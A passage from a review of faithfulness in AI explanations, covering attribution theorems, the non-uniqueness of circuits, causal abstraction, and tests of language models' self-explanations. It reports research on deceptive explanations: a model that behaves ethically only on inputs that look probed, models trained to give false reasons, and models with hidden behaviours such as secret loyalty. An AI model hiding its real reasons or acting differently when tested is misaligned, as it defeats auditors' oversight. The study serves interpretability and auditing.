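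A 2026 result concerns a different problem, what happens to scores after retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" now means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, which is yet another sense of the word. If a lender retrains its model with a different random seed, the new model may rely more on the debt-to-income ratio and less on income. One fixed ranking cannot be right about both models. (Caraker and colleagues also describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. In fact SHAP has both.)

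Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. That may be useful for learning about the data, but it doesn't help an applicant whose loan was decided by one model. If that model relied on income, a faithful explanation should show that, and it should change when the model does. The theorem doesn't rule out such an explanation. Caraker and colleagues say that a ranking based on a single model can be both faithful to that model and complete. But the ranking is unstable, because retraining can reverse the order of correlated features up to half the time.

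### Narrower questions and direct queries

Simple methods can answer some narrow questions. The gradient at an income of 50 is positive for model A and negative for model B, so its sign shows whether a tiny raise would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, while complete and linear methods cannot.

But "sufficiently small" may be too small to be useful. The function x + 0.001 sin(5000x) never differs from the straight line x by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between −4 and 6. For a model like this, the gradient does not predict the effect of any change a person could make.

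The most reliable alternative is to query the model directly. One query shows whether our applicant needed the guarantor, and eight queries give the whole table of decisions. For continuous features, we also need a known limit on how fast the output can change, because otherwise it could spike between the tested points.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a case with ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. A tester wants to know whether changing the pixels by up to 5% can move the output by 1%, given that the output never changes by more than the largest change in any pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random queries would detect such an effect over 90% of the time. This is too optimistic because they leave out effects that appear only when all ten pixels are near the end of their range, which random queries would almost always miss. A grid with three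 well-chosen values per pixel would detect every effect of that size, but it would take 3^10 = 59,049 queries. With twenty pixels, it would take about 3.5 billion.

Direct queries are therefore practical for a few features at a time, and mainly for people who can run the model as often as they like, which customers and outside auditors usually can't. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study auditors who see only individual decisions and their explanations, and who pool these to look for inconsistencies. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries such an audit needs.

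## When several explanations fit the same model equally well

Querying the loan model on all eight kinds of applicant reveals all its outputs, but a single approval can still have more than one explanation. A set of features is a sufficient reason for a decision if it guarantees that decision whatever the other features are, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it guarantees it. For the applicant in the top row, "has a guarantor" is a minimal sufficient reason. So is "steady income and no past default", since neither half guarantees approval alone. The two reasons share no features, so a method that returns only one leaves out the other completely.

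Both reasons are true, and one sentence can state both. Even a very long list of reasons isn't necessarily a problem, because a short description may cover it. For example, if a lender approved everyone who met at least 15 of 30 conditions, an applicant who met all 30 would have about 155 million minimal sufficient reasons, but "any 15 of the conditions" describes them all.

However, a sufficient reason is only a claim about outputs. Consider the version of the loan program that never reads this applicant's guarantor. It is still true that a guarantor would have been enough for approval, but false that the program approved the applicant because of the guarantor. Reasons that are equally good as claims about outputs can therefore differ in how well they describe the process.

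### Methods with different targets

Camburu found that popular explanation methods differ in what counts as the correct answer, and that their designers seldom mention this. One of Camburu's examples is an imaginary model that rates film reviews by fixed rules. It gives 0.9 if the review contains "very good". Otherwise it gives 0.7 for "nice", or failing that 0.6 for "good", and 0 if none of these appear. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" gets 0.9, and two standard methods explain the score like this:

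| Word | Shapley value | In the minimal sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.417 | yes |
| nice | 0.367 | no |
| very | 0.116 | yes |

The minimal sufficient subset leaves out "nice" because "very good" already determines the score. The Shapley values rank "nice" second because they average over shortened versions of the review, and "nice" decides the score in several of them. Both results are correct because the methods address different questions. Camburu points out that researchers had nevertheless compared both kinds of method on the same benchmarks, as if only one answer could be right.

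Sometimes neither method fully explains the model. Another of Camburu's models adds up scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the sum is 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. The minimal sufficient subset is "amazing" and "appearance", which omits the smell and taste scores that cancelled out. The Shapley values include both aspects but give "smell" 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model treats all three aspects alike.

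A subset can also be sufficient even though the model did not use it. Camburu describes a model that rates only the taste and links each sentiment word to the closest aspect in the review. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the first "amazing" counts for the taste and the second for the smell. But if we delete both the first "amazing" and the word "smell", the second "amazing" counts for the taste instead, because no other aspect is left. So "Tastes" and the second "amazing" also form a minimal sufficient subset. Here the Shapley values better reflect what the model used, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

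In all these examples, a few lines of rules explain the model exactly, and the ambiguity comes from reducing those rules to a list of words. Describing the model's steps instead might avoid this ambiguity.

### Equal outputs from different steps

A model's outputs do not determine the steps that produced them. For example, two procedures can compute the earlier rule "approve applicants who have a steady income or a guarantor, but not both", which computer scientists call XOR. Procedure A checks whether the applicant has at least one of the two and whether they have both, and approves if the first is true and the second is false. Procedure B checks whether the applicant has a steady income but no guarantor, and whether they have a guarantor but no steady income, and approves if either is true.

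| Income | Guarantor | A: at least one? | A: both? | B: only income? | B: only guarantor? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | approve |
| no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | approve |
| no | no | no | no | no | no | refuse |

The decisions agree in every row, so nobody could tell which procedure the lender uses by testing applicants, no matter how many they tried. Anyone who saw the intermediate answers would know at once. This case is another counterexample to the model assumption Jacovi and Goldberg described.

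*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a similar pair of small random networks, one with feedback loops and one in which signals only move forward. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, the results have exactly the same probabilities for both networks, so they can't show which is which. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 for one network over the other in about 17 trials.

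Looking inside a trained network is harder because its internal numbers have no labels such as "at least one" or "both". Researchers have to work out the labels, and several sets may fit.

### Many circuits in one small network

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which is mainly about finding circuits with provable guarantees, includes a network small enough to check by hand. It has three hidden units. For an input x between 0 and 1, each unit outputs x, and the network computes the first minus the second plus the third, which gives x − x + x = x. If we keep only the first unit and set the others to zero, the output is still x, and the same happens if we keep only the third. Two different circuits of the same size therefore reproduce the network perfectly.

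Testing more inputs can narrow the choice to one explanation. When x is negative, the first two units output 0 and the third still outputs x, so only the third unit works alone. This makes it the unique smallest circuit, but it still doesn't fully describe how the model handles positive inputs. For those, the model computes exactly x − x + x, and the circuit leaves out the two units that cancel each other.

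Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this problem systematically. They asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation, and they trained tiny networks so that they could check huge numbers of candidates instead of stopping at the first one that worked. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They used both of the strategies that researchers apply to larger models:

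- **Circuit first.** They tried every possible circuit, removing all other neurons and connections, and kept the circuits that still computed XOR without error. They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit. An interpretation passed if every neuron's activations were consistent with its gate and with the gates of the neurons feeding into it.
- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down an algorithm for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they copied the activations of those neurons from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output was what the algorithm predicted. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. A match passed only if it was right for every pair of inputs.

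Suppose some neurons hold procedure A's answer to "both?". If we copy their activations from the run for an applicant with an income and a guarantor into the run for an applicant with only an income, the network should switch from "approve" to "refuse".

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. So the criteria did not determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network it ran.

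Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. When a network of fixed size was trained to compute more gates at once, up to four, the number of explanations fell, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

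Counting these explanations overstates how much some of them conflict. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In 12 of them, the first neuron is a "not both" gate, and in the other 12 it is a "neither" gate. The boundaries they give for the two gates imply that the neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are on, highest when neither is, and in between when only one is. The two labels split these levels into yes and no at different points. A description that kept the levels would be more accurate than either label and would remove the need to choose between them.

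The tests were also easy to pass in one respect, because two yes-or-no inputs allow only four cases, and therefore 16 pairs for each interchange test. Richer tasks allow more demanding tests, but they don't necessarily remove the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

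### Larger models

The evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the ambiguity appears to persist in Pythia, a family of open language models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. It also cites a case in which several parallel pathways in a language model produce the answer at the same time, each using a different part of the text. As with the loan applicant who has both a guarantor and a good record, each pathway might have been enough on its own.

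*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a chosen group of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), different reasonable choices in the analysis produced different circuits, which were not functionally interchangeable. We therefore can't assume that different circuits for the same behaviour represent the same mechanism.

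He and colleagues found some cases where the explanation was unique. They studied sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", which a language model should complete with "Anna". They looked for attention heads that carry the answer, meaning that copying their activations from another sentence makes the model give that sentence's answer. In each of five models that differed only in the random seed for training, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed this test. But the size of the circuit still depended on the pass mark the researchers chose, because with a stricter one, some of the five models needed three heads instead of two.

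### Matching an algorithm to almost any network

The algorithm-first strategy comes from a theory called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, partly to rule out "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. According to the theory, an algorithm describes a network if changes to the algorithm's variables have the same effects as corresponding changes inside the network.

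The difficulty is deciding what counts as "corresponding". Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then look for the algorithm's variables in those coordinates. The usual maps are linear and can only rotate or reflect the activation space, but the theory allows any reversible function.

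Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable list, as texts do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output.
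4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because the second assumption lets a powerful enough map identify the input from the activations. The map can then calculate the algorithm's variables and store them in the new coordinates. After an intervention on those variables, it can produce activations that make the rest of the network give the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map itself then contains the algorithm, regardless of what the network was doing, so procedures A and B would both match any XOR network that meets the assumptions.

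This proves only that such maps exist, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters and the same kind of sentence-completion task as He and colleagues. The two smallest models never learn the task. Yet before the models had any training, non-linear maps matched an algorithm for the task to models of every size, with 100% accuracy on interchange interventions. An untrained model can't complete these sentences, so it can't be using the algorithm to do so, and the perfect score here was no evidence of how the model worked.

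The theorem no longer applies if the maps are restricted to linear functions. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps' scores rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Researchers who use only linear maps may therefore miss a real variable, although they will find variables that aren't there if they allow any map.

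Testing an explanation on new data helps. Sutter and colleagues found that a non-linear map did badly on names that had not appeared in its training. Another safeguard is to run the same analysis on an untrained network, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent signs of brain activity from a standard analysis. An explanation that fits a network with random weights just as well should be treated with the same suspicion as the salmon's apparent brain activity.

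Neither safeguard guarantees a unique answer, nor does linearity. Méloux and colleagues assigned the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons without changing coordinates and still found 159 perfect matches.

### What the ambiguity means for complete faithfulness

An explanation can be completely faithful even if thousands of others pass every test it passes, because explanations that pass the same tests aren't always equally correct. A lender who uses procedure A has a completely faithful explanation available, even if outsiders can't tell it from procedure B. The ambiguity is a serious obstacle to showing that an explanation is completely faithful, but by itself it is weak evidence about whether one exists. It does count against a completely faithful explanation when the proposed terms don't fit the network, as with the neuron that isn't quite a "not both" gate or a "neither" gate, but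 even then it rules out only explanations in those terms.

Others accept several explanations at once, which works if their claims are compatible. "This circuit is enough to compute XOR" can be true of all 85 circuits, just as both reasons for the loan approval are true. It doesn't work for two different algorithms that are each supposed to be the sequence of steps the network follows. Méloux and colleagues compare such rivals to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make the same predictions. Physicists can translate between those two versions, and rival explanations of a network would need a similar translation before anyone could call both complete.

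A third group hopes that stricter criteria will leave only one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's computations over its learned representations form a unique internal explanation, which researchers should try to extract. This assumes that the network's structure determines a single set of representations and that a feasible test can identify it. The full list of operations is unique, but people need a summary of it, and several summaries can fit equally well.

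Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations did not single out one explanation in their experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other, so neither is simpler. The simplest explanation may also be wrong about the process, as in the three-unit network, where a single unit is a simpler explanation than "x − x + x".

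New interventions are a better way to choose between explanations because they add evidence about the model. He et al. describe networks with several hidden units whose reliabilities affect the recorded data only through their product, so no recording, however long, can determine each unit's reliability. Setting one hidden unit by hand a single time is enough to distinguish networks that had looked identical. This approach assumes that researchers know which intervention to try and that the competing explanations predict different results for it.

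Finally, the choice can depend on the explanation's purpose. If the loan applicant's guarantor wants to withdraw, the useful reason is the steady income and clean record, because it shows that the approval would stand. If the clean record turns out to be a mistake, the useful reason is the guarantor. Camburu would similarly let the user choose between kinds of explanation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which explanation is best becomes objective once researchers fix the questions it should answer, the forms it may take, and the measure of error.

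This assumes that people state their purpose openly and don't choose it to suit a favourite explanation. It also assumes that the purpose leaves only one candidate, but several may remain. If some explanations answer every question perfectly, asking fewer questions can't rule any of them out and may let in more. The paper's advice for such cases is to report every explanation that fits. There are two for the loan applicant and more than 45,000 for the small XOR network. The applicant's two explanations together fully answer the question of what would have been enough.

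## The access used to make an explanation and the access used to test it

How many explanations testers can rule out depends on their access to the model. A customer of the lender can only submit an application and read the decision, while an engineer at the lender can stop the program halfway and see whether it has looked at the guarantor. The people who produce explanations also differ in their access. But making an explanation can require different access from testing it.

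### What a method may use

Madsen and colleagues sort explanation methods into six levels, ordered roughly from those that use the least information to those that use the most.

| Level | What the method uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for any input | SEA, which rewords a text until the prediction changes |
| Dataset | Also the training and validation examples | LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for similar texts and takes word scores from it |
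| Gradient | How strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the input | Integrated Gradients |
| Embeddings | The numbers that represent each word in the model | Projection, which draws the words on a map so that similar ones are close together |
| White-box | All weights and operations | Natural indirect effect, which measures how much of a concept's influence passes through particular neurons |
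| Model-specific | Also the details of one type of network | Attention weights |

More access does not guarantee a more faithful explanation. Attention weights come from inside the model, but the dispute over them showed that a large weight on a word does not necessarily mean the word mattered.

SEA, by contrast, needs only the model's outputs, and its explanations are easy to verify. In an invented example from the survey, a model gives "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" a 91% probability of being positive. For "the best and most unpredictable comedy this year", the probability falls to 13%. To check this explanation, a tester runs the model on both versions and makes sure that they mean the same thing. The check is easy because the explanation shows only that this rewording changes the prediction, not why.

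Black-box methods can also mislead. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs, which often look different from real ones. Madsen and colleagues cite a demonstration that a developer can exploit this difference by building a model that behaves ethically on altered inputs and unethically on real ones. For example, a lender's model could use postcodes for real applications but ignore them whenever an input looked altered. The explanation tool would then report that postcodes did not matter, which would be true only of the altered inputs. Someone with access to the weights could at least search for the part of the model that tells the two kinds of input apart.

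### Four combinations

Researchers have tried all four combinations of access for making an explanation and access for testing it.

| | Tested from outside | Tested from inside |
|---|---|---|
| **Made from outside** | A model explains its answer in writing, and an observer uses the explanation to predict its answers to similar questions | A model explains its answer in writing, and researchers look for the concepts it mentions in the model's hidden states |
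| **Made from inside** | Gradients show which parts of the input matter, and an observer uses them to predict the model's decisions on new inputs | A sentence describes some of the model's activations, and researchers change them to see whether the output changes accordingly |

For the top left cell, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as two patients whose records differ in one or two features. Other models guessed how the tested model would answer the second question, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer. With the best of the 18 models tested, the explanations eliminated about a third of the wrong guesses. But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the tested model, led every guessing model to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving,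 which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. Two runs of the model were enough to show that this principle could not be the whole reason.

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) tests a model's written explanations against its hidden states. In one example, a model is asked for the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. It might answer "Sweden" and explain that Ingmar Bergman directed the film and was Swedish. A tool then turns the model's hidden states into words, and the explanation counts as faithful if "Ingmar Bergman" appears in at least one of the relevant states. Among correct answers, 48% of the explanations counted as faithful for the smallest Gemma 2 model and 69% for the largest.

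Finding a representation of Bergman in a hidden state does not prove that the model used it to reach the answer. The model might have represented the director and still gone straight from the film's title to "Sweden". The tool might also miss a concept that is there. Bhan and colleagues distinguish detecting a concept from measuring its influence. For classification tasks, they measure influence by changing the activations associated with the concept.

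*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes a similar distinction for sentences that describe a model's activations. One test gives the sentence to a second model, which tries to reconstruct the activations from it. This can succeed even if the sentence is false. If the describing model always writes "France" when the activations represent Germany, the reconstructing model could learn this code and still recover the activations perfectly. The other test also looks inside the model, but it checks whether the explanation is true by changing the activations. In a well-known example, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If an explanation claims that certain activations represent Texas, researchers can replace them with those for California and see whether the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento.

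*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) studies the remaining combination by testing whether gradients and other internal readings improve an observer's predictions of what the model will do.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Most tests of written explanations use only the model's inputs and outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Self-consistency means that a model's answers and explanations agree with each other. A model could produce its answer in one way and its explanation in another, perhaps with different parameters, and the two could still agree. Parcalabescu and Frank regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

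A verdict of "faithful" from such a test is therefore provisional, because the next change to the input might reveal an inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank compare the tester to a police officer who may have to question a suspect for hours. They think a test of the model's inner workings would be more like a lie detector, which uses signs that a suspect can't easily suppress. As an example of a fault that stayed hidden, they cite models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers took some time to notice that these models could often answer correctly without seeing the first sentence.

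Nobody had compared the existing tests on the same models and data, so Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight of them on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. These are some of the results for judging whether one sentence follows from another:

| What the tester does | What counts as faithful | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts words into the input | The explanation mentions them if the answer changes | 65% | 52% | 58% |
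| Suggests an answer | The reasoning mentions the suggestion if it changes the answer | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Cuts the written reasoning short | The answer changes | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Adds a mistake to the reasoning | The answer changes | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Rewords the reasoning | The answer stays the same | 47% | 71% | 100% |

The answers of GPT-2, an old and weak model, hardly change when its reasoning is altered in any of these ways. It therefore gets full marks when the answer is supposed to stay the same and zero when it is supposed to change. Neither score is good evidence about its explanations. The tests disagree, so they can't all be measuring the same thing, but one of them could still be a good measure of faithfulness. The argument about access is stronger because it applies to every test in the table.

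Parcalabescu and Frank also propose a measure, CC-SHAP. It uses SHAP to estimate how much each word (or piece of a word) in the input contributed to the answer and, separately, to the explanation. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high if the two sets of contributions are similar. For explanations written after the answer, on the same task as in the table, LLaMA 2 7B scored −0.11 and its chat version scored 0.13. Across all the tests, chat models tended to be more self-consistent than the models they were based on, and model size made no clear difference.

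CC-SHAP's advantage is that it compares what the model used for the answer with what it used for the explanation, without anyone having to write special inputs. But Parcalabescu and Frank say it still measures only self-consistency. Madsen and colleagues classify SHAP as a black-box method, so CC-SHAP does not examine the model's internal states either. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) replaces SHAP with activation patching, which changes those states and measures the effect.

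CC-SHAP also makes the doubtful assumption that a faithful explanation must draw on the input in much the same way as the answer did. Suppose a model approves a loan because the applicant has a guarantor, and writes "Ms Ortiz has a guarantor". Her name contributed to the sentence but not to the decision, so the score would drop even though the explanation is true.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested CC-SHAP and other measures on models that had been given known reasons for their answers. In one example, one copy of a model receives the false information that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies should deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons. For the first copy, a good measure should score the explanation "she is a researcher" higher than "she is a lawyer". When explanations were written after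 the answer, CC-SHAP preferred the right one in 35% to 90% of cases, depending on the task and the model. Guessing would achieve 50%. The models did not always adopt the false information, especially in the task with the most extreme results, so some of the variation may not be due to CC-SHAP.

### The case for testing from outside

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, reject the label "self-consistency". They argue that if changing the input changes the model's output, the model's actual reasoning depends on what we changed. We can then check whether the explanation reflects this.

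In one example, Llama 2 70B is given a text about four horses pulling a carriage and asked whether the horses are scrawny. It gives a 75% probability to the answer that the text doesn't settle the question. If the text says "four joyous horses", the model gives a 94% probability to the answer that they are not scrawny, and it explains that the horses are joyous, "so they are not scrawny". This is poor reasoning, but the explanation correctly identifies the word that changed the model's answer.

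Siegel and colleagues accept that the original form of this test is easy to cheat, because an explanation that repeats the whole input will always mention the inserted word. Their version also checks whether explanations mention influential words more often than words that made little difference.

Siegel and colleagues also doubt that tests that look inside a model are any more reliable. Contrast Consistent Search, for example, uses a model's activations to detect when the model gives an answer that conflicts with its internal knowledge, but later researchers found that it often picks up features unrelated to knowledge. Siegel and colleagues suggest that a robust assessment may need both tests that look inside the model and tests that don't.

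Changing the input can show what a decision depends on, as well as whether the model is consistent. If adding a past default turns an approval into a refusal, the decision depended on the applicant's record. But knowing what a decision depends on doesn't fully reveal the reasoning behind it. The earlier procedures A and B always give the same decisions, so by changing inputs and observing decisions, testers can confirm that the decision depends on income, but not which procedure the lender uses.

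An "unfaithful" verdict can also be wrong. Suppose the lender's original model approves an applicant with a steady income, no past default and no guarantor. When we add a past default, the model rejects the applicant, and its explanation is "no guarantor". The test marks this explanation as unfaithful because it does not mention the default. The explanation is incomplete but true, because the model would have approved the applicant with a guarantor.

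Randomness makes a single test result even less reliable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit language models' explanations of themselves, partly because the models can respond differently each time. Parcalabescu and Frank had already run the older tests three times on the same examples and found large differences between runs, though CC-SHAP was much more stable.

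The dispute was still open in November 2026, when *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* said it was unclear whether current measures capture faithfulness, self-consistency or something narrower.

### Models that respond alike to every test

A theorem in *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, October 2026) states the limit of testing from outside more exactly. It concerns detectors meant to determine whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. A detector is behavioural if it relies only on how the model responds to a fixed set of interventions, such as changes to the question or to the written reasoning. Suppose one model gets its answer from its written reasoning, and another model's written reasoning has no influence on its answer. If the two models respond identically to every intervention in the set, any behavioural detector must give them the same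 score.

The proof is that the detector's score depends only on the recorded responses, so identical responses get the same score. Neither a more sophisticated detector nor more data from the same interventions would help.

Suppose two models calculate the price of 12 tickets at 15 euros each with a 10% discount. One works from its written steps but checks them first and corrects any mistakes. The other ignores its written steps and calculates the price separately. If a tester puts an error into the steps, both models still answer 162. The chain of thought is faithful only in the first model, but the tester can't find this out by changing the steps.

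The theorem does not prove that real models come in such pairs. It also depends on the set of interventions, so testers who find a new kind of intervention may be able to tell the models apart. Mohammad and colleagues recommend richer interventions and access to internal states, though they warn that these rely on their own assumptions and can fail in their own ways. The same one-line proof also works for a fixed set of changes to a model's activations. Testers who could record every internal number could distinguish any two different calculations, but would still have to work out what the numbers meant.

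Mohammad and colleagues also built a detector that reads hidden states, and compared it with others on 14,996 chains of thought from eight kinds of model. They scored the detectors on whether their verdicts changed when faithfulness changed and stayed the same when only something irrelevant, such as the wording, changed. Their detector scored 0.72 out of 1, and the best single alternative scored 0.67. But combining four runs of an existing detector with different random seeds raised its score to 0.71. This kind of randomness caused more than 80% of the instability in the verdicts. The new detector also declined to give a verdict on 51% of the chains. Access to hidden states was therefore only a small advantage here. The scores also depend on approximate labels, which the researchers produced by methods such as planting a decisive hint that the reasoning didn't mention.

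### What looking inside adds when the rule is known

Zhong and colleagues avoided the problem of uncertain labels by training known rules into the models. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, to answer yes or no according to randomly chosen decision trees. Each input has ten fields, such as the colour and horsepower of a car someone might buy, and each tree uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned only to give the answer. Another third also learned to state the true rule as their reason, and the rest learned to state a false rule based on fields the true rule does not use.

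An observer then tries to work out each model's rule. The observer is given ten random inputs with the model's decisions and, in most cases, also the model's explanations or the readings from one internal tool. One language model writes down a guess at the rule, and another applies that guess to 90 new inputs.

Before running the experiment, it helps to know when an internal tool could make any difference. Let D be the ten inputs and decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues prove that:

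0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Acc\* is the highest accuracy that any observer could achieve with the information in brackets. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision to someone who already knows D, V and X. If these already reveal the model's rule, I is zero and no tool can improve the predictions. A tool that raises the best possible accuracy by 10 percentage points must add at least 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits, of information per decision. This is so little that, in practice, the bound seriously restricts the gain in accuracy only when the tool adds almost no information.

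The bound also applies only to predicting outputs. Once eight queries have revealed all the loan model's decisions, no tool can improve our predictions, but we could still learn by inspecting the program that it never reads the guarantor input.

The next table gives the average accuracy on the new inputs, with a margin of error of about two percentage points for each figure.

| What the observer gets besides the ten decisions | Models that give no explanation | Models that explain truthfully | Models that explain falsely |
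|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a related method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens, which translates intermediate layers into words | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features, extracted from the activations | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

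When the models told the truth, asking them for explanations worked best. The advantage might have been larger with full explanations, since Zhong and colleagues cut them off after ten tokens, which is probably too few to state the longer rules. When the models lied, the observer did slightly worse with their explanations than with the decisions alone. Gradients and relevance patching helped in all three groups, and more so when the observer had fewer decisions to learn from. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching added about ten percentage points for models that lied or gave no explanation.

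The other internal tools hardly helped. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores the tools gave each field in the car scenario. With relevance patching, more than half of the variation in the scores depended on whether the rule used the field. With the logit lens, nearly half depended on which field it was, and only about 2% on whether the rule used it. So the logit lens gave accurate access to the model's internal numbers, but mostly to those about the input rather than the decision.

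A simple method without internal access did about as well as gradients. It took a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten decisions, and achieved 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups. The method relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which nobody would know about an ordinary model. But the result shows that a correct assumption about the form of the rule can be as useful as internal access.

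These models have labelled fields, at most four of which matter, so they are much simpler than most models people want explained. Yet with four relevant fields, every method was right only 57% to 61% of the time. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent work for about 25 hours on improving the observer. It tested 78 variants and gained only one or two percentage points over relevance patching.

The planted rule is also an incomplete record of the process. After training, each model followed its rule on more than 95% of test inputs, but Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the models use a decision tree internally. So a "faithful" explanation in their experiment correctly states the rule behind the outputs, but not necessarily the steps the model takes to produce them.

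*AuditBench* (2026) found an even smaller role for internal tools. It contains 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that they do not reveal when asked directly. An AI investigator did best with black-box tools, especially when other models helped it think of varied questions, though internal tools helped in some cases. The results may differ from *Pando*'s because Zhong and colleagues' observer had only ten random inputs, while the investigator could keep asking questions until the model revealed the behaviour.

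## What faithfulness tests measure and why they disagree

Many tests of rationales and feature attributions are versions of the erasure tests described earlier, in which the tester removes part of the input and sees how the output changes. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, including faithfulness, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Two measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even when the tester calculates both correctly.

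### Three common measures

Shanklin and colleagues compare three faithfulness tests. In the formulas below, x is the input and s(x) is the model's score for its output, such as the probability of the predicted class. R is a rationale, and φ is a list of feature scores.

- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept). This is how far the score falls when everything outside the rationale is gone, so a low value is good.
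- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed). This is how far the score falls without the rationale, so a high value is good.
- Infidelity = the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over various changes I to the input. The attribution predicts that the change will lower the score by φ·I, which is each feature's score times its change, added up. The square brackets contain the actual fall. A low value is good.

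For the loan applicant in the top row, we can set removed features to 0 and count an approval as 1.

| Rationale | Decision with only the rationale kept | Sufficiency (low is good) | Decision with the rationale removed | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | approve | 0 | approve | 0 |
| Guarantor, income | approve | 0 | refuse | 1 |
| Income, no default | approve | 0 | approve | 0 |
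| Income | refuse | 1 | approve | 0 |

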